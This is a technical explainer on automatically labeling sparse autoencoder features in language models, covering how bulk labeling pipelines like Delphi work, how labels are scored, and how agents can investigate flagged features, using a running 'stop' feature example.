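# Bulk feature labeling with targeted follow-up by agents

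## What features and labels are, and why the work is split in two

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are called activations, and mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what they represent and how the model uses them. Researchers began with neurons, the individual units of the network, hoping that each would track one recognisable thing. Some do, but many more are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several patterns with nothing obvious in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions, so that unrelated concepts share neurons.

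If concepts share neurons, it is better to look for them in directions, which are fixed weighted mixtures of the numbers in the list. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose strength (its activation) a researcher can measure on any text. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation also predicts some concept and turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour to match. People who label hundreds of thousands of features can't check that first, so they tend to call every learned unit a feature and find out afterwards whether it means anything.

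One example of a feature is one that fires on the word "stop" when it comes after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI, a research group that releases open-source tools for this kind of work, used this example in a July 2024 post and credited it to Gao and colleagues. The feature should fire in "we won't stop until morning" and stay at zero in "the bus stop is closed".

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

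Researchers find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder takes the list x of activations for one token and computes f = σ(W₁x + b₁), a much longer list with one number per feature, where σ sets negative (and in some versions weak) values to zero. The decoder then approximates x as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and the columns together are the dictionary.

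*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives one training objective, which is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second counts the features that are switched on, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the SAE could spread every activation across the whole dictionary, and there would be little reason to expect any single entry to mean something. The penalty keeps the number of active features very small. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer than 60 per token in the SAEs it uses. On the "stop" of "we won't stop until morning", the example feature would be one of those few dozen, and it would probably be back at zero on the next token.

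Training produces a numbered table of features without descriptions, so someone has to work out what each row is about. The boundaries between features can also be odd. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a known failure called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature fires instead. For example, an SAE could easily learn a "stop" feature that doesn't fire after "won't", for no reason a person would recognise.

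### What a label is for

A label is a short natural-language description of what a feature responds to or does. Many papers call it an explanation or an interpretation. People use labels to search a dictionary for features they care about and to guess what a feature will do on text they haven't run yet. EleutherAI made the second use precise by treating a label as a classifier and asking whether a reader can tell from the label alone if the feature fires on a passage.

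A label for the "stop" feature can be too broad or too narrow. "The word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every passage where the feature fires, so its recall is high, but it also covers bus stops and full stops, so its precision is low. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It picks out only correct passages but misses every "won't stop". These errors are hard to spot, mainly because both labels look reasonable next to a handful of examples.

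A label can also miss a feature's meaning by describing the text that activates it rather than its effect on the output, or the reverse. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that fired on a jumble of function words and punctuation. That text gave no hint of the feature's meaning, but its effect on the output did, because the feature pushed the model towards "her", "she" and "herself". *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the made-up example of a feature that fires on cat words and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Calling it either a "cat feature" or a "cute feature" would be only half right.

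*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats advice from 2024 work to treat automatic labels only as hypotheses about what features might correspond to. This seems sensible, but the size of the dictionaries makes these hypotheses hard to test.

### Too many features to study one by one

Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models, has dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 262,000 features at every layer, and dictionaries of up to a million at four layers of each model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists 32,000 and 128,000 features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and 65,000 for a single layer of a Mistral model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, or more than five million in total.

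If a person needed ten minutes per feature, going through the larger Gemma dictionary at a single layer would take over twenty working years. Kim and colleagues report that studies inspecting features by hand look at around a hundred.

Agents are faster than people, but running one on every feature would still take an impractical number of tokens. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 0.76 million tokens per feature, and a general-purpose coding agent they ran without a budget used 13.3 million. At the lower figure, one dictionary of 262,144 features would need about 200 billion tokens, and all the layers of Qwen3.5-27B would need about four trillion. A one-shot label, which a model writes in a single call from stored examples, took about a thousand tokens in EleutherAI's setup.

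Most features probably don't deserve a long investigation, no matter how much cheaper tokens get. When OpenAI labeled neurons in 2023, it noted that most of the well-explained ones were not very interesting. A long investigation of the "stop" feature is worthwhile if somebody is relying on its label, or if the label is wrong in a way that would mislead them. A one-line label is enough for the feature next to it, which may fire only on semicolons.

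### A fixed pipeline and an agent loop

The two halves of a hybrid system differ in who or what decides the next step. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides every step in advance. Paulo and colleagues record where each feature fires in a body of text, show a language model some of those passages and ask for a label, then check the label against other passages. Every feature goes through the same steps in the same order, and none has to wait for another's result, so thousands can run in parallel. One pass over the text also serves the entire dictionary, but Liu and colleagues point out that this pass is nearly all overhead when someone wants to know about only a few features.

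The pipeline's weakness is that it can't follow up. If most of the "stop" passages it happens to draw contain "don't", the model may well write the narrow label, and the pipeline has no step for testing "won't".

An agent loop has that step, because an investigator agent chooses its own next experiment. The agent is a language model with tools that let it write a sentence, run it through the model under study and read off the activation. Given the narrow label, it might try "won't stop". If the feature fires, the label has to widen, and the natural next test is "can't stop" or "never stop". If it doesn't fire, the agent has reason to suspect absorption and look for the other feature. Liu and colleagues say they use an agent because the next operation depends on the evidence so far, so nobody can write the sequence down in advance. The instructions to such an agent can be short. *AnyBottle*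 (2026), which concerns image features, tells its agent to run small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, revise its hypothesis after each result, and give a final answer once it is confident, or after 25 rounds at the latest.

The fixed pipeline, often called "deterministic", follows the same sequence of steps every time, but its output can vary. It may draw its example passages at random, and the model that writes the label may word it differently on a second run. Designers can remove some of this variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixes how many passages come from each band of activation strength and has the labeling model always take its most likely next token. The choice of labeling model still matters because different models often produce contradictory labels for the same feature, as Kim and colleagues note. Determinism also doesn't distinguish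 pipelines from agents. Liu and colleagues set the randomness of their agent's model to zero too, but the steps the agent takes still depend on what it finds.

### Where the combination came from

Bulk labeling in this form goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published on 9 May 2023, before SAEs had become the standard tool. OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives a typical one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI said that the vast majority scored badly. This was partly because many neurons are polysemantic, but the labels were also at fault. The full paper, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), credits Leo Gao with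 first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

In the same work, scores went up when GPT-4 went beyond the fixed pipeline by proposing possible counterexamples and revising its description based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI wrote that it would eventually like models to form, test and iterate on hypotheses the way a researcher does.

A group at MIT took up that idea, first in 2023 with an agent that probed black-box systems through language alone, and then with MAIA, which studied neurons in vision models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). MAIA could look up the images that activated a neuron most strongly, generate new ones, edit them (give a horse antlers, say) and measure the response. On 100 units from each of three models, its descriptions predicted behaviour better than those of a system that only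 captioned stored images, and they were often about as good as those of human experts using the same tools. It still needed people to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few samples. It was also slow and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using it to describe 100 neurons cost about $65 for one model and $116 for another.

By mid-2024, researchers had one method that had covered 307,200 neurons, mostly badly, and another that had covered 300 fairly well. In a post of 30 July 2024, EleutherAI suggested combining the two approaches, using cheap, scalable methods to map out the features and expensive, detailed ones to supplement them. It also proposed choosing features for the second stage by comparing the ordinary pipeline's labels with descriptions from self-interpretation, in which a researcher inserts a feature into the studied model's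 processing of a placeholder word and asks the model what the word means. Where the two disagreed, an agent such as MAIA would look for the true explanation.

This suggestion takes up two sentences of a long post, and none of the post's experiments, which are all about writing and scoring labels, runs an agent on the disagreements. The selection rule also misses cases where two bulk labeling methods make the same mistake. In the running example, if both call the feature "the word 'stop'", they agree, and nobody investigates. Kim and colleagues compare labels from three models in a system where humans do the inspecting, and they add a second set of checks because agreement may only reflect shared biases. Agreement is probably weaker evidence that a label is right than disagreement is that something is wrong.

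### One feature's way through the system

Here is an invented example of how the "stop" feature might go through a hybrid system. Each step has a counterpart in the work above.

The system first scans a large body of text and stores the passages where each feature fires. For this feature, it keeps a few dozen passages, all containing "stop". A language model reads them and writes a label, in this case "the word 'stop'". A second model then scores the label by using it to sort passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. The label may score very well even if it is too broad, because passages drawn at random seldom contain "stop". EleutherAI raised this problem with its own scores, noting that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

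The label would therefore pass on its score alone. It gets flagged because another method labeled the same feature "refusing to quit", which doesn't match. The feature then goes into a short queue with others that look doubtful or that bear on a question somebody is asking.

An agent reads the feature's stored passages and notices that nearly all of them contain a negation. It writes "please stop the car", and the activation is zero. It then writes "don't stop" and "won't stop", and both activate the feature. "Don't quit" gives zero, which rules out the second label. After a few more attempts, the agent proposes "'stop' directly after 'don't' or 'won't'" and tests that label on new sentences. The system stores the new label with the sentences, their activations and a note that an agent produced it. Readers need the note because the label is in a table with a quarter of a million others, nearly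 all of which are based on a single model call.

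## How a pipeline labels every feature

Delphi, the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper, is a good pipeline to follow from start to finish because they published its prompts and tested most of its settings. In their terms, the explainer is the language model that writes the labels, and the scorer is the one that tests them.

### The scan

For the scan, Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens. All later steps use the activations that Delphi stores during the scan, so a feature that never fires then can't get a label.

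In a large dictionary, many features fire rarely or never during the scan. Paulo and colleagues scanned for the 131,000 features that an SAE had learned at each layer of Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of them never fired and 30% fired 200 times or fewer. But only 5% never fired when the stretches were 1,024 tokens long, the length used in training the SAE. When the text came from the Pile, a closer match to the training data, only 1% never fired. So most of the features that never fired were missed because the scan hadn't reached the text they respond to, not because they were broken.

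### Choosing the passages

For each feature, Delphi draws 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues expect passages this short to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and they left those features for later.

The most important choice is which 40 passages to show. The traditional choice is the passages that activate the feature most strongly, where the pattern is usually clearest. Delphi can also sample at random from all passages where the feature fires, or take equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range.

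Feature 209 in layer 8 of the Gemma dictionary shows how much the choice of examples can change a label. Given only the top examples, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another in chemistry, computing or physical space. Given examples from the whole range, it described words for separation in space or time, such as buffers, zones and cushions, together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the first scored 0.80 and 0.74. If the scorer saw Delphi's usual 200 test passages, the second label led to about 14 mistakes on detection and the first to 52. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as well as to the idea of a buffer, but the top examples showed only the idea.

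Using examples from the whole range can also produce a worse label. Another Gemma feature, in layer 32, fires most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer wrote a label about food when it saw only the top examples, and that label scored 0.89 on both tests. It wrote a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles when it saw examples from the whole range. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

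On a test set of more than 500 features, sampling passages from the whole range scored slightly better than using only the top examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 with passages from every tenth of the range and 0.73 with top examples only, and the median detection scores were 0.74 and 0.72. For single features, the difference can be much larger in either direction, and the pipeline can't determine in advance which method will work better. The number of passages matters less. Going from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and going to 60 didn't help.

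### Writing the label

The explainer in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Its prompt shows each passage in full, with double angle brackets around the tokens where the feature fires and a list of their activations underneath. The explainer must write a short description of what the passages have in common. It may ignore uninformative passages but must not list alternative interpretations. A few worked examples come first, including one where the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon". The label must appear on the last line in a fixed format so that a program can collect it.

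The ban on alternatives keeps the labels short, but it probably makes them worse for polysemantic features. If a feature fires on two unrelated things, the explainer has to either leave one out or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

Asking the explainer to reason step by step made the pipeline slower without improving the scores. A better explainer didn't help much either. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, against 0.76 for Llama 70B and 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 8B. A human who labeled 100 of the features also got 0.75. Since a person and two large models all scored about the same, the limit on the scores is more likely to be the passages or the test than the explainer's intelligence.

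### Scoring the label

OpenAI's original test was simulation scoring. A model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token t of some held-out text. If sₜ is the prediction and aₜ the true activation, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²)

A perfect simulation scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. This is a demanding test of whether the label picks out the right tokens, but people usually run it on passages where the feature fires, so it measures false alarms poorly. Gao and colleagues' *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces the "stop" example to OpenAI's 2023 paper. There, a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and a label covering every "stop" still got a high simulation score. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries because their features are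 more specific, so broad labels miss more detail.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less and treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection scoring, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, and predicts with a 1 or 0 whether the feature fires in each. This tests whether the label picks out the right kind of passage, but not whether it identifies the right word within it.

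Fuzzing covers that gap. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, all the passages activate the feature, but in two of every seven the program marks randomly chosen inactive tokens instead of the active ones. A label can score well on fuzzing without capturing the context at all. One of Paulo and colleagues' labels, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked, the scorer could tell that the label fitted, but so many English sentences contain such a verb that the label was no use for sorting passages.

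Fuzzing is also more lenient than simulation. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing, since a marked address is easy to tell from marked ordinary words. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which pieces of the address activated the feature.

Embedding scoring takes even less compute. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors and measures how similar they are. The score is the chance that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This works for labels about topics but fails for labels about grammar. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding. In simulation, the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. But a sentence that contains "plus"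 isn't about conjunctions, so its vector is far from the label's. A label about words for movement and progression had the opposite result, scoring 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation.

Two other scores appear less often. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label makes a passage easier to predict, and whether this gain is larger for activating passages. The gain for a passage x and label z is log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀), where z₀ is the filler description "Various unrelated sentences". In generation scoring, a model writes new sentences from the label and the researcher counts how many activate the feature. This can catch a label that is too broad, because a model given the label "the word 'stop'" will probably write some sentences about bus stops, which don't activate the feature. It misses a label that is too narrow, such as "don't stop", because every sentence written from that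 label will activate the feature.

All of these scores concern what makes a feature fire. Intervention scoring concerns what the feature does. The researcher amplifies the feature while the model writes, and then measures how much more likely the label seems to a scorer that has read the result:

S = E[log p(z | text with the feature amplified)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)]

A hard enough push can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities. They also write separate labels for this test, based on the tokens whose probability rises most. One Gemma feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its ordinary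 label got a detection score of 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a poor score sometimes means that the pipeline wrote the wrong kind of label for an understandable feature.

### A score for the "stop" labels

EleutherAI's detection test used 50 passages where the feature fires and 20 where it doesn't. A scorer that said yes to everything would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, which looks respectable. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

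balanced accuracy = ½ × (activating passages accepted / 50 + non-activating passages rejected / 20)

Saying yes to everything now gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

Suppose 30 of the activating passages for the "stop" feature contain "don't stop", the other 20 contain "won't stop", and the scorer applies every label correctly. The result then depends on where the 20 non-activating passages come from. In the table, they are either random text that never contains "stop" or passages about bus stops and full stops.

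| Label | Activating passages accepted | Balanced accuracy, random text | Balanced accuracy, other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 30 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On random text, the broad label gets a perfect score, the same as the right label. The narrow label scores lower, even though everything it picks out is correct. On the harder passages, the broad label does no better than guessing. Plain accuracy would not have shown this, because both wrong labels get 50 of the 70 harder passages right. EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues both suggest looking for harder passages among those that activate neighbouring features, whose directions are similar to the feature's own.

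### Filters and rules without a language model

Some features are simple enough that a program can identify them before the explainer sees anything. EleutherAI described two filters.

The first finds features that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. Let A be whether the feature fires and P the position. Their mutual information is

I(A; P) = Σ p(a, p) log [p(a, p) / (p(a) p(p))]

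If the feature fires equally often at every position, then p(a, p) = p(a)p(p), so every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. If it fires only on the third token, the sum is well above zero. In GPT-2, such features made up less than 0.1% of any layer, so the filter avoids little labeling work. But the explainer would almost certainly mislabel the features it catches, because an excerpt from the middle of a document doesn't show its position there.

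The second filter finds features that fire on a particular token in any context. It first keeps features with at most twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. For each of those tokens, it then builds two nonsense sentences from the token and 19 others picked at random from the vocabulary, and checks how many sentences still activate the feature. If nearly all of them do, the context is irrelevant and the token itself becomes the label. The "stop" feature would pass the first step because it fires on only one word. It would fail the second because random tokens almost never put "don't" before "stop", so it would go on to the explainer. EleutherAI found that context-free features are a substantial part of GPT-2's early layers, so this filter could save a lot of labeling there.

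Rules can also replace the written label. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) turns a neuron's top-activating examples into a set of token patterns. The program takes a passage, finds the token with the highest activation, and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. It then replaces each remaining token with padding to see which ones matter. Finally, a small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the tokens that matter, and the program keeps those that still give at least half the activation.

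On "we won't stop until morning", the program would start with "stop", find the activation too low, and extend the pattern back to "won't stop". DistilBERT might then suggest replacing "won't" with "don't", and the program would find that "don't stop" also activates the feature. The procedure is fixed, but it runs a small experiment of a kind Delphi leaves out, and it could recover the full rule even if the scan had found only "won't".

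Foote and colleagues built these graphs for every neuron in a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest GPU. On held-out passages, the first-layer graphs had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.84. A table of every token that had ever activated the neuron had a higher recall, 0.89, but a precision of only 0.45, which is the "any 'stop'" mistake. A table that also required the same five preceding tokens had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.13, which is an extreme form of the "only after 'don't'" mistake. By the last layer, the graphs' precision had fallen to 0.38 and their recall to 0.68, because later neurons respond to ideas that many different words can express.

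Gao and colleagues ran an improved version on SAE features, mainly because measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was extremely expensive, while rules take little compute. The results varied widely by feature. The rule for one feature, which appears to fire on words like "pranks" and "Prankster", had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The rule for another, which fires inside dates and strings of digits, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* concedes that the method captures only very simple patterns. For those patterns, rules have an advantage over prose because a program can search them exactly and run them on new text without a model to interpret them.

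### Training a small model to write labels

A single call to an explainer can produce a poor description. Transluce, a research lab, had GPT-4o-mini write five descriptions of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Four of them, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", had simulation scores between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, in which GPT-4o-mini identified fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" as the trigger, scored 0.86.

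The obvious remedy is to write many labels and keep the best, as Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) do in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. To make this practical, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the simulation scoring. They then generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the top-scoring label for each. An untuned GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the tuned model achieves with 50. They also trained a Llama 8B explainer on the tuned model's best labels, and it scored slightly higher still. For their released database, which covers all 458,752 neurons in the model they studied, they nevertheless used the best of 25 labels from the tuned GPT-4o-mini because they could get those faster.

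On 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's labels. The scoring model was trained on automatic labels, which could have biased it in their favor, but they also scored higher with an untuned scorer, at 0.38 to 0.34. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the automatic method generated 25, so some of the gap may come from the extra attempts.

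Picking the best of many labels also makes the choice of test more important, because any bias in the score affects which label is kept. Choi and colleagues scored labels on 20 top-activating passages and only five random ones, so the broad "stop" label could easily score highest. They acknowledge that the labels don't cover weaker activations and report that precision mattered when people used the labels for steering.

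### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two alternatives to Delphi's intervention labels for describing what a feature does. Both use little enough compute to label whole dictionaries, and neither needs a scan. VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication, w = W_U · LayerNorm(v), where v is the feature's direction and W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The 50 highest and 50 lowest entries of w show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and an explainer writes a label from them. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random prompts with and without the feature turned up, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

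They tested these labels and ordinary ones on thousands of features from several models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge read one set of text from the model with the feature turned up and two sets made with other features. The judge then had to pick the set that matched the label, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

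Ordinary labels did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, and in Gemma 2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10%. But the input test is easy to pass, because the averages only have to come out in the right order. The label "the word 'stop'" would very likely pass if even one of its five sentences contained "don't stop".

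The two kinds of label often describe different things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs by hand, choosing features whose labels passed both tests, and judged only 41 similar. In 23 pairs, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23, the two labels described different parts of one meaning. For example, one feature fires on business competition and promotes words about war, a combination that suggests trade wars and bidding wars. In the other 13, the labels had no clear relation.

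Output-based methods also work on some features that the scan misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that had never fired on the stored text and built prompts from the tokens and labels that VocabProj and TokenChange produced. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from its MLP layers, the blocks that contain the neurons. In most of these cases, the start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Activating a feature proves that it can fire, but not that its label is right. The methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they are of little use for features that track position or anything else that single tokens can't express.

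### Labels from natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are another source of labels. An NLA includes a component trained to turn the activations at one layer of a model into a written description. Neuronpedia, an online database of features, has tried giving this component a feature's direction in place of real activations. Neuronpedia calls the method "super unscientific", since the component wasn't trained to describe single directions. The labels look reasonable, and they cost less than ordinary ones because the prompts are short.

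A more careful approach keeps the inputs realistic. It takes a feature's top passages, cuts each off at the token where the feature fires most strongly, and has the NLA describe the model's activations at that point. An explainer then writes the label from these descriptions instead of the passages. In principle, this could help with middle-layer features, whose meaning may not be obvious from the surrounding words. It could also mislead, because the NLA describes everything the model represents at that token, not just the feature.

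In 2026 a researcher compared this method, a variant of it and ordinary labeling on 40 random features from a 262,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the labels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them. The three methods scored about the same, and all were close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On the embedding test, around 40% of the labels were closer to non-activating passages than to activating ones.

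The researcher blamed the way the data was split. The explainer wrote each label from the feature's five strongest passages, and the scorer tested the label on the next ten, which often had little in common with the first five. One feature's top three passages were about selling things on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site, and the ordinary label mentioned Redbubble. The fourth passage looked like a help page from a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

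The split is a flaw, but it probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. Paulo and colleagues also wrote labels from only the top passages and tested them on passages from every tenth of the activation range, including weaker ones, yet their median scores were 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.72 on detection. They gave their explainer 40 passages, compared with five here, and used a different model and dictionary. Any of these differences could account for the rest of the gap. With only 40 features and every method near chance, the comparison can't show whether NLA descriptions make better or worse labels than the passages themselves.

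## Flagging labels that are probably wrong

Once every feature has a label, the system has to decide which labels an agent should check, a step called triage. The agent should get features that bear on a question somebody is asking and features whose labels are probably wrong. There is no list of correct labels to compare against, so the system has to find the wrong ones through indirect signals, most of which come from data the pipeline has already stored.

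### Signals of a bad label

The simplest method is to flag every label whose detection or fuzzing score, or average of several scores, is below a cut-off. This catches labels that are too vague to sort passages, but it can miss broad labels like "the word 'stop'". A low score also doesn't show whether the explainer missed a clear pattern or the feature has no pattern to find. A high score doesn't prove that the feature reflects something the model learned, because in many settings SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights get label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

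Disagreement between independently written labels is a second source of evidence. Kim and colleagues turn it into a number by splitting the labels from three explainers into phrases and grouping the phrases that mean similar things. The consensus score is

S = ⅓ Σₖ ½(Eₖ − 1) · Wₖ

where Eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k and Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in it. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1, so a long label counts no more than a short one. Suppose two explainers write "the word 'stop'" and the third writes "refusing to quit". The "stop" group has E = 2 and W = 2, so it contributes 1. The other group has only one explainer and contributes nothing, which makes S about 0.33. If all three write "the word 'stop'", S is 1, and the shared mistake gets through.

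Agreement between labels is stronger evidence when the explainers are more independent. In Kim and colleagues' setup, Llama 3.1 70B was given 20 passages from across the activation range, while the labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs. The different inputs probably lead to more disagreement, but they also make any agreement more convincing.

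A gap between a label's detection and fuzzing scores hints at what is wrong with the label. EleutherAI recommended running both tests because together they can show whether the scorer accepts passages for the right reason. If detection is high and fuzzing is low, the label probably describes the right kind of passage but misses the tokens that matter, as "people refusing to give up" might for the "stop" feature. The opposite gap suggests that the label fits the marked words but also words in most other passages, as the earlier label about linking verbs does.

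To catch labels that are too broad, the system tests each label on the harder passages described earlier, which activate a neighboring feature but not the labeled one. Neighbors are features whose directions have high cosine similarity. If the scorer judges that many of these passages match the label, the label needs narrowing.

Comparing neighbors can also reveal a problem that no single label shows. One of Kim and colleagues' features fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a neighbor fires only on "state". Each label looks accurate on its own, but together they suggest that the first feature fires on words with that prefix except "state". An agent could add this exception to the label, but removing it from the feature would require a different SAE.

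The system can also check whether a feature's activation is spread over many tokens by measuring the strongest token's share of the total activation in a passage. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the centre token of the stored passages, which is nearly always the strongest, carried 68% on average for 50 features of GPT-2 small. A much lower share suggests that the feature responds to a topic or a style. The marked tokens will then include many words like "the" and "of", and the explainer may describe those words and miss the topic. This is a weak signal by itself because a spread-out feature can have a good topic label.

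None of these checks tests how the feature affects the output. To test that, the system can amplify the feature, as TokenChange does, and compare the label with the tokens the feature promotes most. A large effect that the label doesn't mention is a reason to investigate, as with the Pythia feature that promotes "her" and "she". Input scores are a poor substitute because interpretability correlated only weakly with steering performance across 90 SAEs for three models (rank correlation about 0.30).

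### What DECODE found about why labels fail

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interface that combines several of these signals, and people use it to decide what went wrong. They tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Each feature had a label from each of the three explainers, and each label had a detection, a fuzzing and an embedding score, for nine scores per feature.

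Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE. They first looked at pairs of features with a similarity above 0.40, then judged whether each feature's labels were adequate, and then assigned a cause to the failures. At each stage, a classifier learned from their decisions and applied them to the features they hadn't seen. To make good use of their time, DECODE showed them typical cases first, then cases where the classifier had low confidence, and then cases where it had high confidence but other classifiers gave different answers.

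| Category | What it means | Features assigned by each expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the passages | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no clear pattern in common | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a word fragment | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243 to 731 |
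| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

About half of the features were well explained. Another 43 to 46% were noisy, and only 5 to 9% had bad labels because of the explainer. If this is right, a hybrid system would gain little from sending most of the badly labeled features to an agent. An agent can fix a label that missed a pattern, but most of these features have no pattern to find.

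The exact shares are uncertain because nearly all of them come from the classifier. The experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, and they put 18 to 24% of these in the noisy group. That sample wasn't random, so it doesn't give the true share, but noisy features outnumbered explainer errors in it by about three to one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic and output-centric features may deserve a category of their own. An agent that can run new text or steer the model might be able to explain some of these features.

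To check the categories, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labeled the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand, and the researcher decided the final answers. Kim and colleagues used macro-F1 to measure agreement with those answers. This metric combines precision and recall for each category and averages the categories equally. The experts' manual decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62 overall. The final answers reflect one person's reading of the categories, so the scores don't measure accuracy against a known truth.

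The same test included a rule that used fixed thresholds and no human judgment. It scored 0.36, close to the experts' 0.37 to 0.41 for their full sessions, but it made different mistakes. It correctly identified 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and it classified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67 to 87% of the noisy features. The rule's cut-off may be part of the problem, because it accepted average scores as low as 0.35, although random guessing gets 0.5 on each score.

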